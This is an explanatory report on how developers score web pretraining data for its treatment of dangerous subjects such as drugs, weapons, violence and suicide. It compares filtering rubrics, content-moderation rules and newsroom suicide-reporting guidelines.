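# Scoring Training Documents for Responsible Treatment of Dangerous Subjects

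## What does it mean to score a document for how it treats a dangerous subject?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model processes an enormous collection of documents, called the corpus, and is adjusted slightly at each step to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues any text a user gives it in the manner of the corpus. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

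Much of the corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a cleaned version of the English pages in the April 2019 snapshot. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 156 billion tokens in C4's 365 million documents. FineWeb, a later corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, according to the paper that introduced it, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

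No team of people can read that much text, and some of it is about drugs, weapons, massacres and suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a Microsoft study by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), estimates that 2.1 to 4.1 percent of pages in web corpora promote a harm or help with it ("Toxic"), and that 3.4 to 10.6 percent merely discuss one ("Topical"). If harmful pages are of ordinary length, 2 percent of FineWeb comes to 300 billion tokens, about twice the size of C4. A developer who removed every page on a dangerous topic would probably throw out more discussion than promotion. Scoring is an attempt to tell the two apart, so the score should depend much more on how a document treats its subject than on what the subject is.

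### Why developers filter before training

A developer could leave harmful pages in the training data and teach the finished model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works badly because attackers find ways around the refusals, and because it is very hard to make a model forget unsafe material once it has absorbed it. For both points, the paper relies on earlier studies, several of which share some of its authors.

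The case for filtering early is stronger when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, because nobody can recall or update a published file. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to release, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures. Moonshot had also changed the later, trial-and-error stage of training, so the gap is not due to pretraining data alone.

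"Cyber-related" is a topic that, read literally, includes a history of a famous computer worm and a guide to patching a server as well as working attack code. Maini and colleagues favor filtering, but they warn that deleting unsafe pages outright also discards historical and scientific information. Most schemes in this field start from that concern.

### Word lists and what they removed

The developers of early models could mostly avoid the problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) note that Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books with no filter for harm. Once developers turned to the open web for more text, they needed a test that could run on hundreds of millions of pages. A word list takes very little computation and needs no training data, but it ignores context.

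C4's developers removed every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the list had removed about 30 million documents, or 8 percent of documents, containing 42 billion tokens, or 21 percent of tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, as one would roughly expect, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

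Next the auditors sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others contained science, medicine and health, or legal and political text. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the auditors read, 22 percent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

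The list also removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an artifact. Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists altogether. They also pointed out that blocklists can miss hateful writing that uses none of the listed words.

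Some developers applied lists to a page's address instead of its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains and a score for each address based on the listed words it contains, weighted by severity. Others trained classifiers to recognize toxic language. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several of these filters on fresh web pages, the classifiers removed less than the C4 word list did, but they still affected groups unevenly. One classifier, which the developers of another public corpus had used, removed 0.89 percent of the sentences naming Western women and 0.21 percent of those naming Western men.

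A toxicity classifier also measures the wrong thing for this purpose. It detects rude or hateful sentences, and a calm guide to poisoning someone may contain none. Mendu and colleagues add that a classifier limited to "safe" and "toxic" can wrongly label a medical article on suicide prevention toxic because it contains the term "self-harm".

### The scoring pipeline

In 2024 the FineWeb team published the method now in general use, which they developed to find the educational pages in their corpus. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, call it the dominant approach to quality filtering since that year. It has five steps.

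Scoring starts with a rubric, the written criteria for a score. The FineWeb-Edu rubric runs from 0 to 5 and adds up points. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a third point if it is fit for classroom use and introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. The fifth point is for pages outstandingly suited to teaching children. Small choices in the wording have large effects. The FineWeb-Edu team found that adding up points worked better than asking for one overall rating, and they aimed the rubric at school level to keep the labeling model from favoring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

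A strong model then applies the rubric to a sample. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random pages. Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would cost far too much, so the third step is to train a small scorer to reproduce its scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that roughly represents its content, and a simple regression predicts a score from those numbers. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested it on the other 50,000.

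On the held-out pages, the small scorer reached an F1 of 82 percent at the cutoff the team chose. F1 combines precision (the share of the pages it picked that deserved picking) and recall (the share of the deserving pages that it picked). Llama's own labels were the standard of correctness, so the figure measures how well the small model copies Llama, not whether Llama's labels were right.

The last two steps are to score every document and apply a threshold. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The team kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the corpus. A test model trained on the selected text scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb.

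The recipe is still in use two years later. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German, using 500,000 labeled pages and three small scorers, one each for coherence, information value and educational quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the original FineWeb-Edu prompt and only adds information about the language.

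Maini and colleagues applied the same procedure to safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the FineWeb-Edu sample on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher means less safe, and gave a short reason for each score. A mid-sized language model using the same rubric and a small embedding model trained on the labels then scored the corpus, and the researchers took the higher of the two scores. This catches more unsafe pages, because a page is missed only if both models score it too low, but it also gives more safe pages a bad score. Developers can delete the pages a threshold flags, rewrite them, or attach a warning tag.

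Three features of the pipeline make trouble for a score that is supposed to measure treatment.

- Small scorers can pick up style in place of substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting web pages in the manner of Wikipedia raised their FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject domains. Human raters using the same rubric also gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the labeling model, though on pages chosen because the rewriting had moved their scores most. A safety scorer with the same habit would be lenient toward any dangerous text in an encyclopedic tone.
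- They can pick up topic as well. The FineWeb-Edu rubric asks about teaching value, yet the scorer heavily favored pages about education and history and cut back on business, entertainment and travel. Some of that is surely legitimate. The worry for safety is a scorer that learns to react to the word "heroin" whatever the page does with it.
- Embedding models accept only a limited length of text. Maini and colleagues therefore cut long pages into chunks for these scorers and kept the worst chunk's mark. If an article condemns something in its opening and describes it in detail three pages later, the scorer may see the description without the condemnation.

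Labeling can also fail for the documents most needed to train a safety scorer. When Idahl and colleagues sent documents to commercial models for labeling, the providers' content filters sometimes blocked the problematic ones, and people had to label a small subset by hand.

### Four properties behind one label

"Harmful" can mean several things when a rubric applies it to a document. Four of them need separate names.

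Topic is what the document is about. Framing is how it treats the topic, for instance by explaining, reporting, warning, joking or recruiting. Operational detail is information specific enough to help a reader carry out a harmful act, whatever the framing. Endorsement is approval or encouragement of a harmful act, with or without such detail. Endorsement overlaps with framing, since praise is one way of treating a subject, but a document can endorse an act without being framed as praise. For example, an extremist site can publish what otherwise looks like a news report but calls the attacker a martyr throughout.

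Six imaginary documents show how the properties combine.

| Document | Topic | Framing | Operational detail | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Encyclopedia article on the Opium Wars | Opium, trade, war | Explains | None | None |
| B. Harm-reduction leaflet for people who inject drugs | Drug injection | Advises and warns | Some, on injecting at lower risk | None |
| C. News report of a stabbing | Knife violence | Reports | Little or none | None |
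| D. Post praising an attack, with no instructions | Political or personal violence | Praises | None | Strong |
| E. Neutral manual for making an illegal weapon | Illegal weapons | Instructs in a flat tone | High | None stated |
| F. Exposé that condemns such a manual but reproduces its steps | Illegal weapons | Condemns | High | None; disapproves openly |

A filter by topic catches all six. The C4 word list consisted of obscene words and slurs, so it would probably have missed the weapon manual (E), but it would have removed the leaflet (B) if the leaflet mentioned that infections also spread through sex.

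Documents D and E might both deserve a bad score, but for unrelated reasons. D teaches nobody how to do anything, but a developer fears that a model will pick up its attitude. The concern with E, which has no attitude to pick up, is that a model could repeat its steps. If both get the same score, the developer can no longer treat them differently, for example by rewriting one and deleting the other.

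The leaflet is hard to score because it tells people how to inject a drug, which fits the definition of operational detail, but does so that fewer of them die. A rubric that marks down all practical information about drug use will penalize the leaflet. If the rubric instead exempts any text with a protective purpose, scorers need a way to recognize that purpose. A safety warning isn't reliable evidence of it, since people who write weapon manuals can add one too.

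Idahl and colleagues object to single scores on similar grounds. They argue that one quality score merges properties that different users need separately, and that a carefully reasoned legal analysis may score low only because it is poor teaching material. Their models give each document 18 labels, using a rubric of about 8,000 words. Only one label, a five-level rating of content safety, is for harm. The label for content type may carry some information about framing, but there is no separate label for operational detail or endorsement.

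### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using a word and mentioning it, which addresses part of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example of "Jim went to Paris", where the writer uses "Jim" to talk about a person, and "'Jim' has three letters", where the writer mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Simple cases like these are easy to classify, but philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. Quotation marks are not a reliable test, because writers often leave them out and can use and mention the same words at once. For example, a reporter who writes that the court said the law "makes no sense" is reporting both the court's opinion and its wording.

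Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the use-mention distinction to harmful text. They focus mainly on counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims online. Someone who writes that the charge of greed against Jews comes from medieval stereotypes has to repeat the charge to reject it. Journalists, teachers, courts and people testifying about abuse also have to repeat harmful language. A scorer that considers only the words will give low scores to both the rebuttal and the slander, and informal writing often lacks quotation marks that would help distinguish them.

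The distinction helps in judging endorsement, because a writer can mention a slogan without approving of it, though a quoted slur can still hurt people. Operational detail is different because instructions work whether or not the writer endorses them. The writer of document F mentions the manual and condemns it, but a reader who wants the weapon can follow the steps in F as easily as the steps in E.

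## How do existing rubrics separate discussing a danger from promoting it?

Developers have published at least three rubrics for pretraining data that could, in principle, separate a history article from a weapon manual. Maini and colleagues score documents from 0 to 5, Mendu and colleagues label them Safe, Topical or Toxic, and Idahl and colleagues assign each one of five safety values. All three rubrics mention context or intent, but only Mendu and colleagues built their labels around it. Companies that moderate chatbots and videos have also distinguished discussing a danger from promoting it, usually in plainer terms.

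### The SafeLM scale

Maini and colleagues trained a family of models named SafeLM and scored the training text with a rubric, the SafeLM scale. Their prompt defines the task as judging whether a text is appropriate for the public, for education or for general audiences. The scorer returns a number based on the text's content, context and tone, along with a reason of a few words, such as "financial advice" or "WMD" (weapons of mass destruction).

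| Score | Name | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities; suits everyone, including children |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, references to alcohol, mild romance, casual mentions of stressful topics |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults or sarcasm; mild financial, legal or medical advice with no disclaimer or professional backing; brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy |
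| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes or prejudice without aggressive intent; sexual themes that stop short of graphic; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs; extremist beliefs or conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activities; detailed advice that could lead to harm; encouragement of self-harm, violence or other dangerous acts |
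| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats and calls to action against people; promotion of illegal or harmful acts, or instruction in them; graphic adult content involving illegal acts; disclosure of private information |

Up to a score of 3, the scale works much like a film rating. A newspaper's one-line note that police charged a man with burglary earns a 3 because it briefly mentions a crime. A page that offers a self-harm helpline also earns a 3, although neither text encourages anything. Detailed references to illegal activities earn a 4, with no exception for history or reporting, so on a literal reading a thorough chapter on Prohibition is less safe than a careless paragraph on the same subject.

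Attitude counts a little at the lower levels. A disclaimer can keep mild medical advice from scoring a 2, and prejudiced remarks belong at 3 only if they lack aggressive intent. Attitude becomes a main criterion at 4, which covers encouragement of self-harm and violence, and at 5, which covers promotion of harmful acts. But a text can also reach 4 through detail alone, or reach 5 by disclosing someone's address.

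The scoring rule makes this harder to correct. The FineWeb-Edu rubric adds up points, whereas a SafeLM scorer gives the highest score that any criterion supports. This rule is reasonable because two paragraphs of bomb instructions should not average out over a long, harmless page. But it also means that adding text to a document can raise its score and almost never lower it, so surrounding the instructions with history, criticism or warnings usually makes no difference. The one clear exception is the disclaimer at level 2.

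GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the labels, probably did not apply the rubric this literally. Maini and colleagues mention that most pages in the corpus score 0, which would be unlikely if every passing reference to politics or religion received a 2 and any crime a 3, as the rubric specifies. The model seems to have taken context into account and scored ordinary pages lower than the rubric's wording requires. This gives ordinary pages more suitable scores, but it means that some of the judgment about framing comes from GPT-4o-mini and would change with the labeling model. Llama models, for example, often gave a 4 or 5 where GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers gave a 0.

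In the prompt's only worked example, someone writes that "we should overthrow the government" because everyone in it is corrupt and uncaring. The model answer is a 4 for "illegal activity", on the grounds that the text advocates an illegal act and promotes extremist beliefs. But promoting illegal acts and calling for action against a group are both criteria for a 5, so the text should arguably get a 5. The distinction between encouraging (4) and promoting (5) is evidently too fine to be applied correctly even in the prompt's own example.

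The example is also a strange choice if the aim is to teach framing. The sentence is a political opinion with no plan attached, and the prompt has no matching case in which a historian or a court quotes the same words. Such a pair would have given the scorer information that the list of criteria does not.

### Topical and Toxic

Mendu and colleagues base their taxonomy on the difference between discussing a danger and promoting it. They apply the labels Topical and Toxic separately to each of five categories of harm, so a page can be Topical for illegal activities and Toxic for hate. The paper illustrates both labels for each category.

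| Harm | Examples of Topical | Examples of Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremism, criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of ethnic hatred, endorsement of terrorism, harassment campaigns |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation, political radicalization |
| Sexual content | Clinical health resources, artistic nudity, education about consent | Graphic exploitation, material that normalizes acts without consent |
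| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity awareness, debate on drug policy, ethical hacking tutorials | Detailed fraud guides, promotion of darknet markets, methods for exposing private details |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programs, clinical guidelines on eating disorders | Romanticized suicide methods, pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse |

This taxonomy treats history much better than the SafeLM scale does. The paper's example of a Topical page on violence is a Britannica history of riots and protests in the United States, and nothing in the taxonomy suggests that more detail about the riots would make the page Toxic. A page that only reports a hateful statement or a violent incident, with no intent to justify it, also should not be Toxic, though the paper's scorers often got such pages wrong.

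The Toxic column mixes endorsement, such as romanticizing suicide, with operational detail, such as a fraud guide that may express no attitude at all. Its sample page for self-inflicted harm explains how to vomit quickly and quietly, which is dangerous to someone with an eating disorder even if the page never praises the behavior. Combining the two kinds is reasonable if the developer plans to delete everything in the column. But it fits poorly with Mendu and colleagues' description of the taxonomy as a classification by intent and severity, because a neutrally worded manual has no stated intent and the Toxic column has no grades of severity.

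Hacking tutorials are difficult to classify by intent. An ethical hacking tutorial is Topical and one for criminals would presumably be Toxic, but the two could contain the same commands in the same order and differ only in their introductions. The paper's sample Topical page is an IBM explainer on what ethical hacking is, which is much easier to classify than a tutorial.

For ideological harm, the distinction is between attributing a claim and asserting it. Mendu and colleagues print a few labeled snippets from a benchmark they built with their taxonomy. One, labeled Topical, says that a German doctor published findings that microwaves change DNA and can lead to cancer. Another, labeled Toxic, asserts that a vaccine releases massive doses of a protein into the brain. Two snippets are weak evidence, and the subject of vaccines may have led to the Toxic label. But if attribution made the difference,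 a writer could avoid that label by crediting misinformation to someone else.

Much of what the Toxic label catches hardly requires separating discussion from promotion. Toxic pages made up 4.1 percent of the Common Crawl sample, and sexual content accounted for 2.2 of those percentage points. Most of it was plain pornography, which is recognizable without judging how the page frames its subject. The harder categories are rarer, with 0.2 percent of pages labeled Toxic for hate and violence, compared with 1.2 percent labeled Topical. In FineWeb the gap was wider, at 0.3 and 3.5 percent. A filter that confused the two labels in this category would mostly remove pages that discuss hate and violence.

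The paper's definition of Safe is slightly inconsistent. In the text, Safe covers only material unrelated to any of the five harms, but the caption to the taxonomy describes it as "educational". A school lesson on the Holocaust is therefore Topical according to the text but could be Safe according to the caption. This doesn't affect a developer who keeps both Safe and Topical pages, but anyone who counts Topical pages or treats them differently from Safe ones needs to know which definition the scorer followed.

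### The safety value in propella-1

Idahl and colleagues wrote far more instructions for judging educational value than for content safety. The instructions for educational value include a decision tree, lists of telltale keywords and several borderline cases, while those for content safety consist of five definitions and three one-line notes.

The lowest value, "safe", is for text that suits every setting, including a workplace. The next, "mild_concerns", covers occasional mild profanity and brief mentions of sensitive topics that the writer handles appropriately, such as historical discussions. The middle value, "nsfw" (not safe for work), covers explicit sexual content, graphic violence and graphic medical description. The fourth, "harmful", covers promotion of dangerous activities, hate speech, glorified violence and dangerous how-to guides. The top value, "illegal", covers promotion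 of clearly illegal activities and material that breaks the law in major jurisdictions, such as terrorist content and child exploitation.

A history of a sensitive subject therefore scores one step above the bottom of this rubric, whereas it would score 3 or 4 on the SafeLM scale. The phrase "handled appropriately" lets the scorer consider how a document treats its subject at a level where a SafeLM scorer considers only whether the subject is mentioned. Under the rubric's three notes, medical and educational discussions may be appropriate, discussing a harmful topic to educate differs from promoting it, and material fit for experts may be unsafe for a general audience.

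These notes can conflict. For a surgical textbook, the note on context supports "safe" and the note on audience supports "nsfw", and the rubric has no rule about which should win. It also has no note on how to handle an educational text that contains a dangerous how-to guide. The models that labeled the training data received the full instructions, about 14,000 tokens, but the small propella-1 models run on a prompt of about 800 tokens and have to learn the finer points from labeled examples.

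The order of the values is also questionable, because they don't all measure the same thing. The step from "safe" to "nsfw" mainly concerns who should see the text, "harmful" concerns whether it could hurt someone, and "illegal" concerns whether the law forbids it. A lawful guide to a suicide method could kill a reader, yet it would rank below a harmless text that is illegal because of a secrecy rule.

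Idahl and colleagues treat content safety as ordinal, meaning that the values have a fixed order, and measure agreement on it with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two values. If one scorer picks "safe" and another picks "mild_concerns", the penalty is 1 unit. It is also 1 unit if they pick "nsfw" and "harmful", which could mean mistaking a self-harm manual for a graphic medical description. If they pick "safe" and "illegal", the penalty is 16 units (4²). The calculation assumes that neighboring values are equally far apart, which suits a five-star rating better than these safety categories.

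### How moderators state the rule

Moderation rules apply to chatbot answers, customers' applications or uploaded videos, so none fits a training document exactly. But several address problems that the pretraining rubrics leave to the scorer's judgment.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit in which companies and universities develop shared AI benchmarks. An acceptable answer about violent crime may describe the crime or give information about it, but an answer is unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the crime. The test uses the same three verbs for sex-related crime, nonviolent crime, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. "Enable" corresponds to operational detail, and the other two verbs to endorsement. Maini and colleagues used an earlier MLCommons list of hazards to report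 what kinds of harmful text their data contained, but they did not build the "enable, encourage, or endorse" criterion into their scale.

MLCommons applies a different rule where it thought description itself does damage. For the sexual exploitation of children, an answer that merely describes abuse is unacceptable. The hate rule prohibits demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics, with an exception for education that treats the victims respectfully. Fictional characters may say things the chatbot may not. For example, one bank robber in a story can urge another to go through with a heist.

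Ghosh and colleagues also try to define how much detail counts as enabling. They accept common knowledge, meaning information that is generic, high level and too indirect to act on. An answer goes beyond common knowledge if it reveals secret or obscure information, or if it assembles available facts into a plan of action. This is a much better test than checking for technical words, but it is harder to apply to web pages, since everything on a public page is already available in some sense. The guidance partly addresses this by naming bomb recipes as something chatbots should avoid even though they exist online. Web pages also lack a user's question, which raters of chatbots can check for signs of malice.

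Microsoft's filter for AI applications on its Azure cloud service has four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels, from Safe to High. As of mid-2026, Safe covers violent terms in contexts such as education, media, history, medicine and science. A Microsoft definition from 2025 similarly exempted "journalistic, scientific, medical, and similar professional contexts". The principle of exempting content based on its context is clearer in these definitions than in any of the pretraining rubrics.

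The detailed list for violence partly undoes this separation. References to genocide, the Holocaust or known mass shootings are Medium even "without endorsement or glorification". The list does not limit this rule to graphic references, a limit that could reconcile it with the Safe level. Instructions for hurting or killing someone are also Medium. Information about the leaders of terrorist groups is High, as is recruitment advice, so an encyclopedia article could be rated High. Technical specifications of guns, however, are Safe.

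Customers set the level at which the filter acts. Microsoft put sober references to the Holocaust at the same level as instructions for murder, Medium, so no setting keeps the first and blocks the second. A customer who blocks from Medium upward risks losing the historical references along with the instructions, while raising the threshold to High to keep the history also lets the instructions through.

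YouTube reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule. If it does, they consider whether its educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context justifies an exception. Useful context includes basic facts about what the video shows, condemnation or an opposing view, and a warning that explains the harm. Footage of a violent robbery is more likely to qualify if it comes with the time, place and reason for posting than if it has a laughing emoji over it. Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that YouTube extended the exception in December 2025 to public-interest material such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches.

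A third check limits the other two. Some content may be kept off the site whatever its context, including instructions for suicide, for bombs meant to injure people and for manufacturing firearms. Good framing can make a disturbing scene acceptable, but it does not normally make such instructions acceptable.

YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* allows a documentary to show people using drugs if it discourages drug use and gives no information on how to make or buy drugs. The policy counts instructions as a form of promotion and does not accept "Don't try this at home" as sufficient context. Under the policy, a news piece on choking games may be fine while clips taken from it are not. The same problem arises when a scorer reads a web page in chunks.

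YouTube also requires that context for the most dangerous subjects appear in the video or audio itself, because the description may not appear when someone embeds the video on another site. Similarly, a program that extracts the main text of a web page may drop a banner identifying the site as a researchers' archive of extremist propaganda, leaving the scorer with only the propaganda.

### Six documents under three rubrics

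The table applies the three pretraining rubrics to the six imaginary documents from the previous section. The author assigned the scores by applying the written criteria, and a trained scorer might well answer differently. Where a cell has two answers, the rubric supports both.

| Document | SafeLM scale | Microsoft taxonomy | propella-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Article on the Opium Wars | 3, or 4 if it covers the smuggling in detail | Topical | mild_concerns |
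| B. Harm-reduction leaflet | 4 as detailed medical advice, 5 as instruction in an illegal act | Topical by purpose, Toxic as instructions for drug use | mild_concerns by intent, harmful as a how-to guide |
| C. News report of a stabbing | 3, or 4 if detailed | Topical | mild_concerns, or nsfw if graphic |
| D. Post praising an attack | 4 as encouragement, 5 as promotion | Toxic | harmful, or illegal as terrorist content |
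| E. Neutral weapon manual | 5 | Toxic | harmful or illegal |
| F. Exposé that reproduces the manual | 5 | Topical by intent, Toxic by content | mild_concerns by intent, harmful as a how-to guide |

The SafeLM scale does worst on rows A, C and D, where a detailed history, a detailed news report and a post praising an attack can all get a 4. The other two rubrics, which consider framing, separate these documents easily.

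The rubrics largely agree on how to rate the weapon manual (E). The SafeLM scale gives it a 5 under its criterion on instruction, which does not require the text to express any attitude. The Microsoft taxonomy labels it Toxic by analogy with fraud guides, since its examples do not mention weapons. A scorer that took intent seriously might hesitate, because the manual states none. In propella-1, the choice between "harmful" and "illegal" depends on the scorer's view of the law, and laws on making weapons at home differ between countries.

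The SafeLM scale is cruder than the other two rubrics but more cautious about the exposé (F). It treats the exposé as the manual with extra text around it, so the score stays at 5. That is hard on the journalist but safe, because the steps still work. The other two rubrics give the journalist's purpose some weight, but neither has a rule for a good purpose combined with a working recipe. If the scorer labels the page Topical and the developer keeps Topical pages, the steps go into the training data.

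The moderation rules are firmer on F, the exposé. It fails the MLCommons test because it enables the act, which is enough on its own even though the exposé condemns the act. If the weapon is a firearm or a bomb meant to injure people, YouTube also lists such instructions among the content that can't get an exception.

The SafeLM scale errs the other way on the harm-reduction leaflet (B). The leaflet contains advice on injecting, so the criterion that flags the manual can also flag the leaflet, and the leaflet's purpose cannot lower the score. Mendu and colleagues list addiction rehabilitation among their Topical examples and instructions for substance abuse among their Toxic ones. The leaflet fits neither example, since it neither tries to end drug use nor encourages it. For propella-1, the result depends on whether the scorer gives more weight to the note on intent or to the words "how-to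 guide".

Moderation rules do not clearly classify the leaflet either. MLCommons counts the unlawful use of drugs among nonviolent crimes, and advice on injecting arguably enables it. Its self-harm rule allows encouragement of risky acts such as smoking when harm is not the desired result, but its crime rule has no such exception. YouTube's documentary example seems to support allowing the leaflet, which does not explain how to make or buy drugs. However, the leaflet may still count as instructions, and the documentary discourages drug use, which the leaflet might not.

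### What a single ordered scale cannot express

A better-worded prompt could fix some of these failures. An explicit exception for history would help with the Opium Wars article, and a pair of examples contrasting quotation with advocacy would help with the news report. Rewording would not fix the other failures, because they come from reducing several properties to one ordered score.

Suppose one developer wants to delete the post praising an attack (D) but keep the manual (E) for a specialized model, and another wants the reverse. Any ordered scale either scores one document worse than the other or ties them. A threshold that removes one document also removes everything with the same or a worse score, so the scale can work for at most one of these developers.

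A SafeLM scorer writes a short reason beside its score, and reasons like "hate speech" and "illegal instructions" could help tell the two documents apart. But the small embedding model outputs only the score, and free-text reasons are awkward to filter by across billions of pages.

Separate labels for each harm, as in the Microsoft taxonomy, solve part of the problem. The post would be Toxic under hate and violence, and the manual would be Toxic under illegal activities. The labels separate the two documents only because their topics differ. A post that celebrates homemade guns and a manual for building them would both be Toxic under illegal activities, and the developer again couldn't treat them differently.

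A single scale still has practical advantages. It takes little work to produce, needs only one threshold, and loses no information about the majority of pages, which are harmless in every respect. A developer who intends to delete every dangerous page may not care why a page is dangerous. The scale loses the most information about documents like the leaflet, which has both practical detail and a protective purpose. A middle score would put the leaflet beside prejudiced jokes and moderate violence, and a developer who saw only the number could not tell them apart.

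## What do newsrooms, health agencies and encyclopedias require of texts on suicide, drugs and violence?

Several organizations have written rules for how to write about dangerous subjects. The most detailed rules concern suicide, because many studies link certain kinds of coverage to further deaths. The rules on drugs and violence are less detailed and leave more to judgment.

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth edition of its guide for journalists. In the United Kingdom, newspapers and magazines regulated by IPSO must follow the Editors' Code of Practice, whose Clause 5 covers suicide. IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* explains how the regulator applies the clause, and The Editors' Codebook's *Reporting suicide* gives the clause's wording and summarizes past rulings. The helpline charity Samaritans publishes stricter advice in its *Media Guidelines for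 Reporting Suicide* (2026).

British television and radio follow the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The relevant parts are *Section one* (2021), on protecting children, *Section two* (2021), on harm and offense, and *Section three* (2024), on crime and hatred. For drugs, Australian journalists can use *Helpful ways to communicate about AOD* (alcohol and other drugs) from Mindframe, a media guidance program.

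| Source | Rules out or discourages | Allows | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Describing the method or site, sensational language, single-cause explanations, details of suicide notes | The method, if editors insist: once, mid-story, in general terms | Help services, accurate facts, stories of coping |
| The Editors' Codebook, on Clause 5 | Excessive detail of the method | Inquest reports; more detail if the public interest justifies it | Care in selecting details |
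| Samaritans | Any mention of method, known locations, dramatic headlines, prominent placement | Sensitive, factual coverage of deaths and recovery | A helpline and the message that suicide is preventable |
| Ofcom | Glamorizing violence in a way others may copy; suicide methods and essential criminal techniques without justification | Portrayals of crime, and extreme views that meet a challenge | Context, and suitable scheduling |
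| Mindframe | Exaggeration, stigmatizing labels | Balanced reporting of the harms of drugs | Comparative figures, experts, people who have used drugs |

IPSO and Ofcom can rule against publishers or broadcasters, while WHO, Samaritans and Mindframe can only advise. The advisory documents cover much more, probably because only a regulator needs a test that a committee can defend in a disputed case.

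### Detail of method

Samaritans has the strictest advice on method, which is that journalists should not name it at all, especially in a headline. WHO also tells them not to describe it, and specifically mentions the type, quantity and combination of drugs, how the person obtained them, and any brand name. Clause 5 is less strict. It requires care to avoid "excessive detail of the method used" and protects the right to report legal proceedings such as inquests. According to the Codebook, naming the general method may be relevant, but giving the particular object or the number of pills is likely to be excessive. A report that names only the general method therefore complies with Clause 5 but goes against Samaritans' advice.

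IPSO considers a detail excessive if the reader does not need it to understand the events. In 2018, its committee ruled on reports in the Northampton Chronicle & Echo and the Gloucestershire Echo about the death of a woman who had taken an overdose by an unusual method. Both papers named the substance. The Northampton paper also gave the amount, what the woman had mixed it with and how much would be lethal. The committee ruled that these details could help someone copy the act, and upheld the complaint. The Gloucestershire paper gave the concentration in the woman's blood but not the amount needed or how to obtain or take the substance, so the committee found no breach.

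The two reports covered the same subject, and neither paper was recommending anything. The important difference between them was a few facts. None of the three pretraining rubrics includes a pair of examples like this, though it isolates operational detail about as well as real documents can.

A detail that would otherwise be excessive can also be allowed if it is necessary. The Editors' Codebook describes a complaint against the Lancaster Guardian, which had reported the position of the gun in a man's death. IPSO allowed the detail because the coroner had called it key to the conclusion that the man acted intentionally. The Oxford Mail could report unusually full evidence about a scientist's death because the evidence explained why anyone had suspected a third party. But IPSO ruled against The Forester, which had named a household object within easy reach of any reader and argued that doing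 so would address local rumors.

A scorer with a fixed list of forbidden details would get the Northampton case right and the Lancaster case wrong. The Lancaster mistake may not matter much for training data. IPSO makes the exception so that readers can follow a coroner's reasoning, which justifies printing the detail in the Lancaster case but is a weak reason to teach it to a language model.

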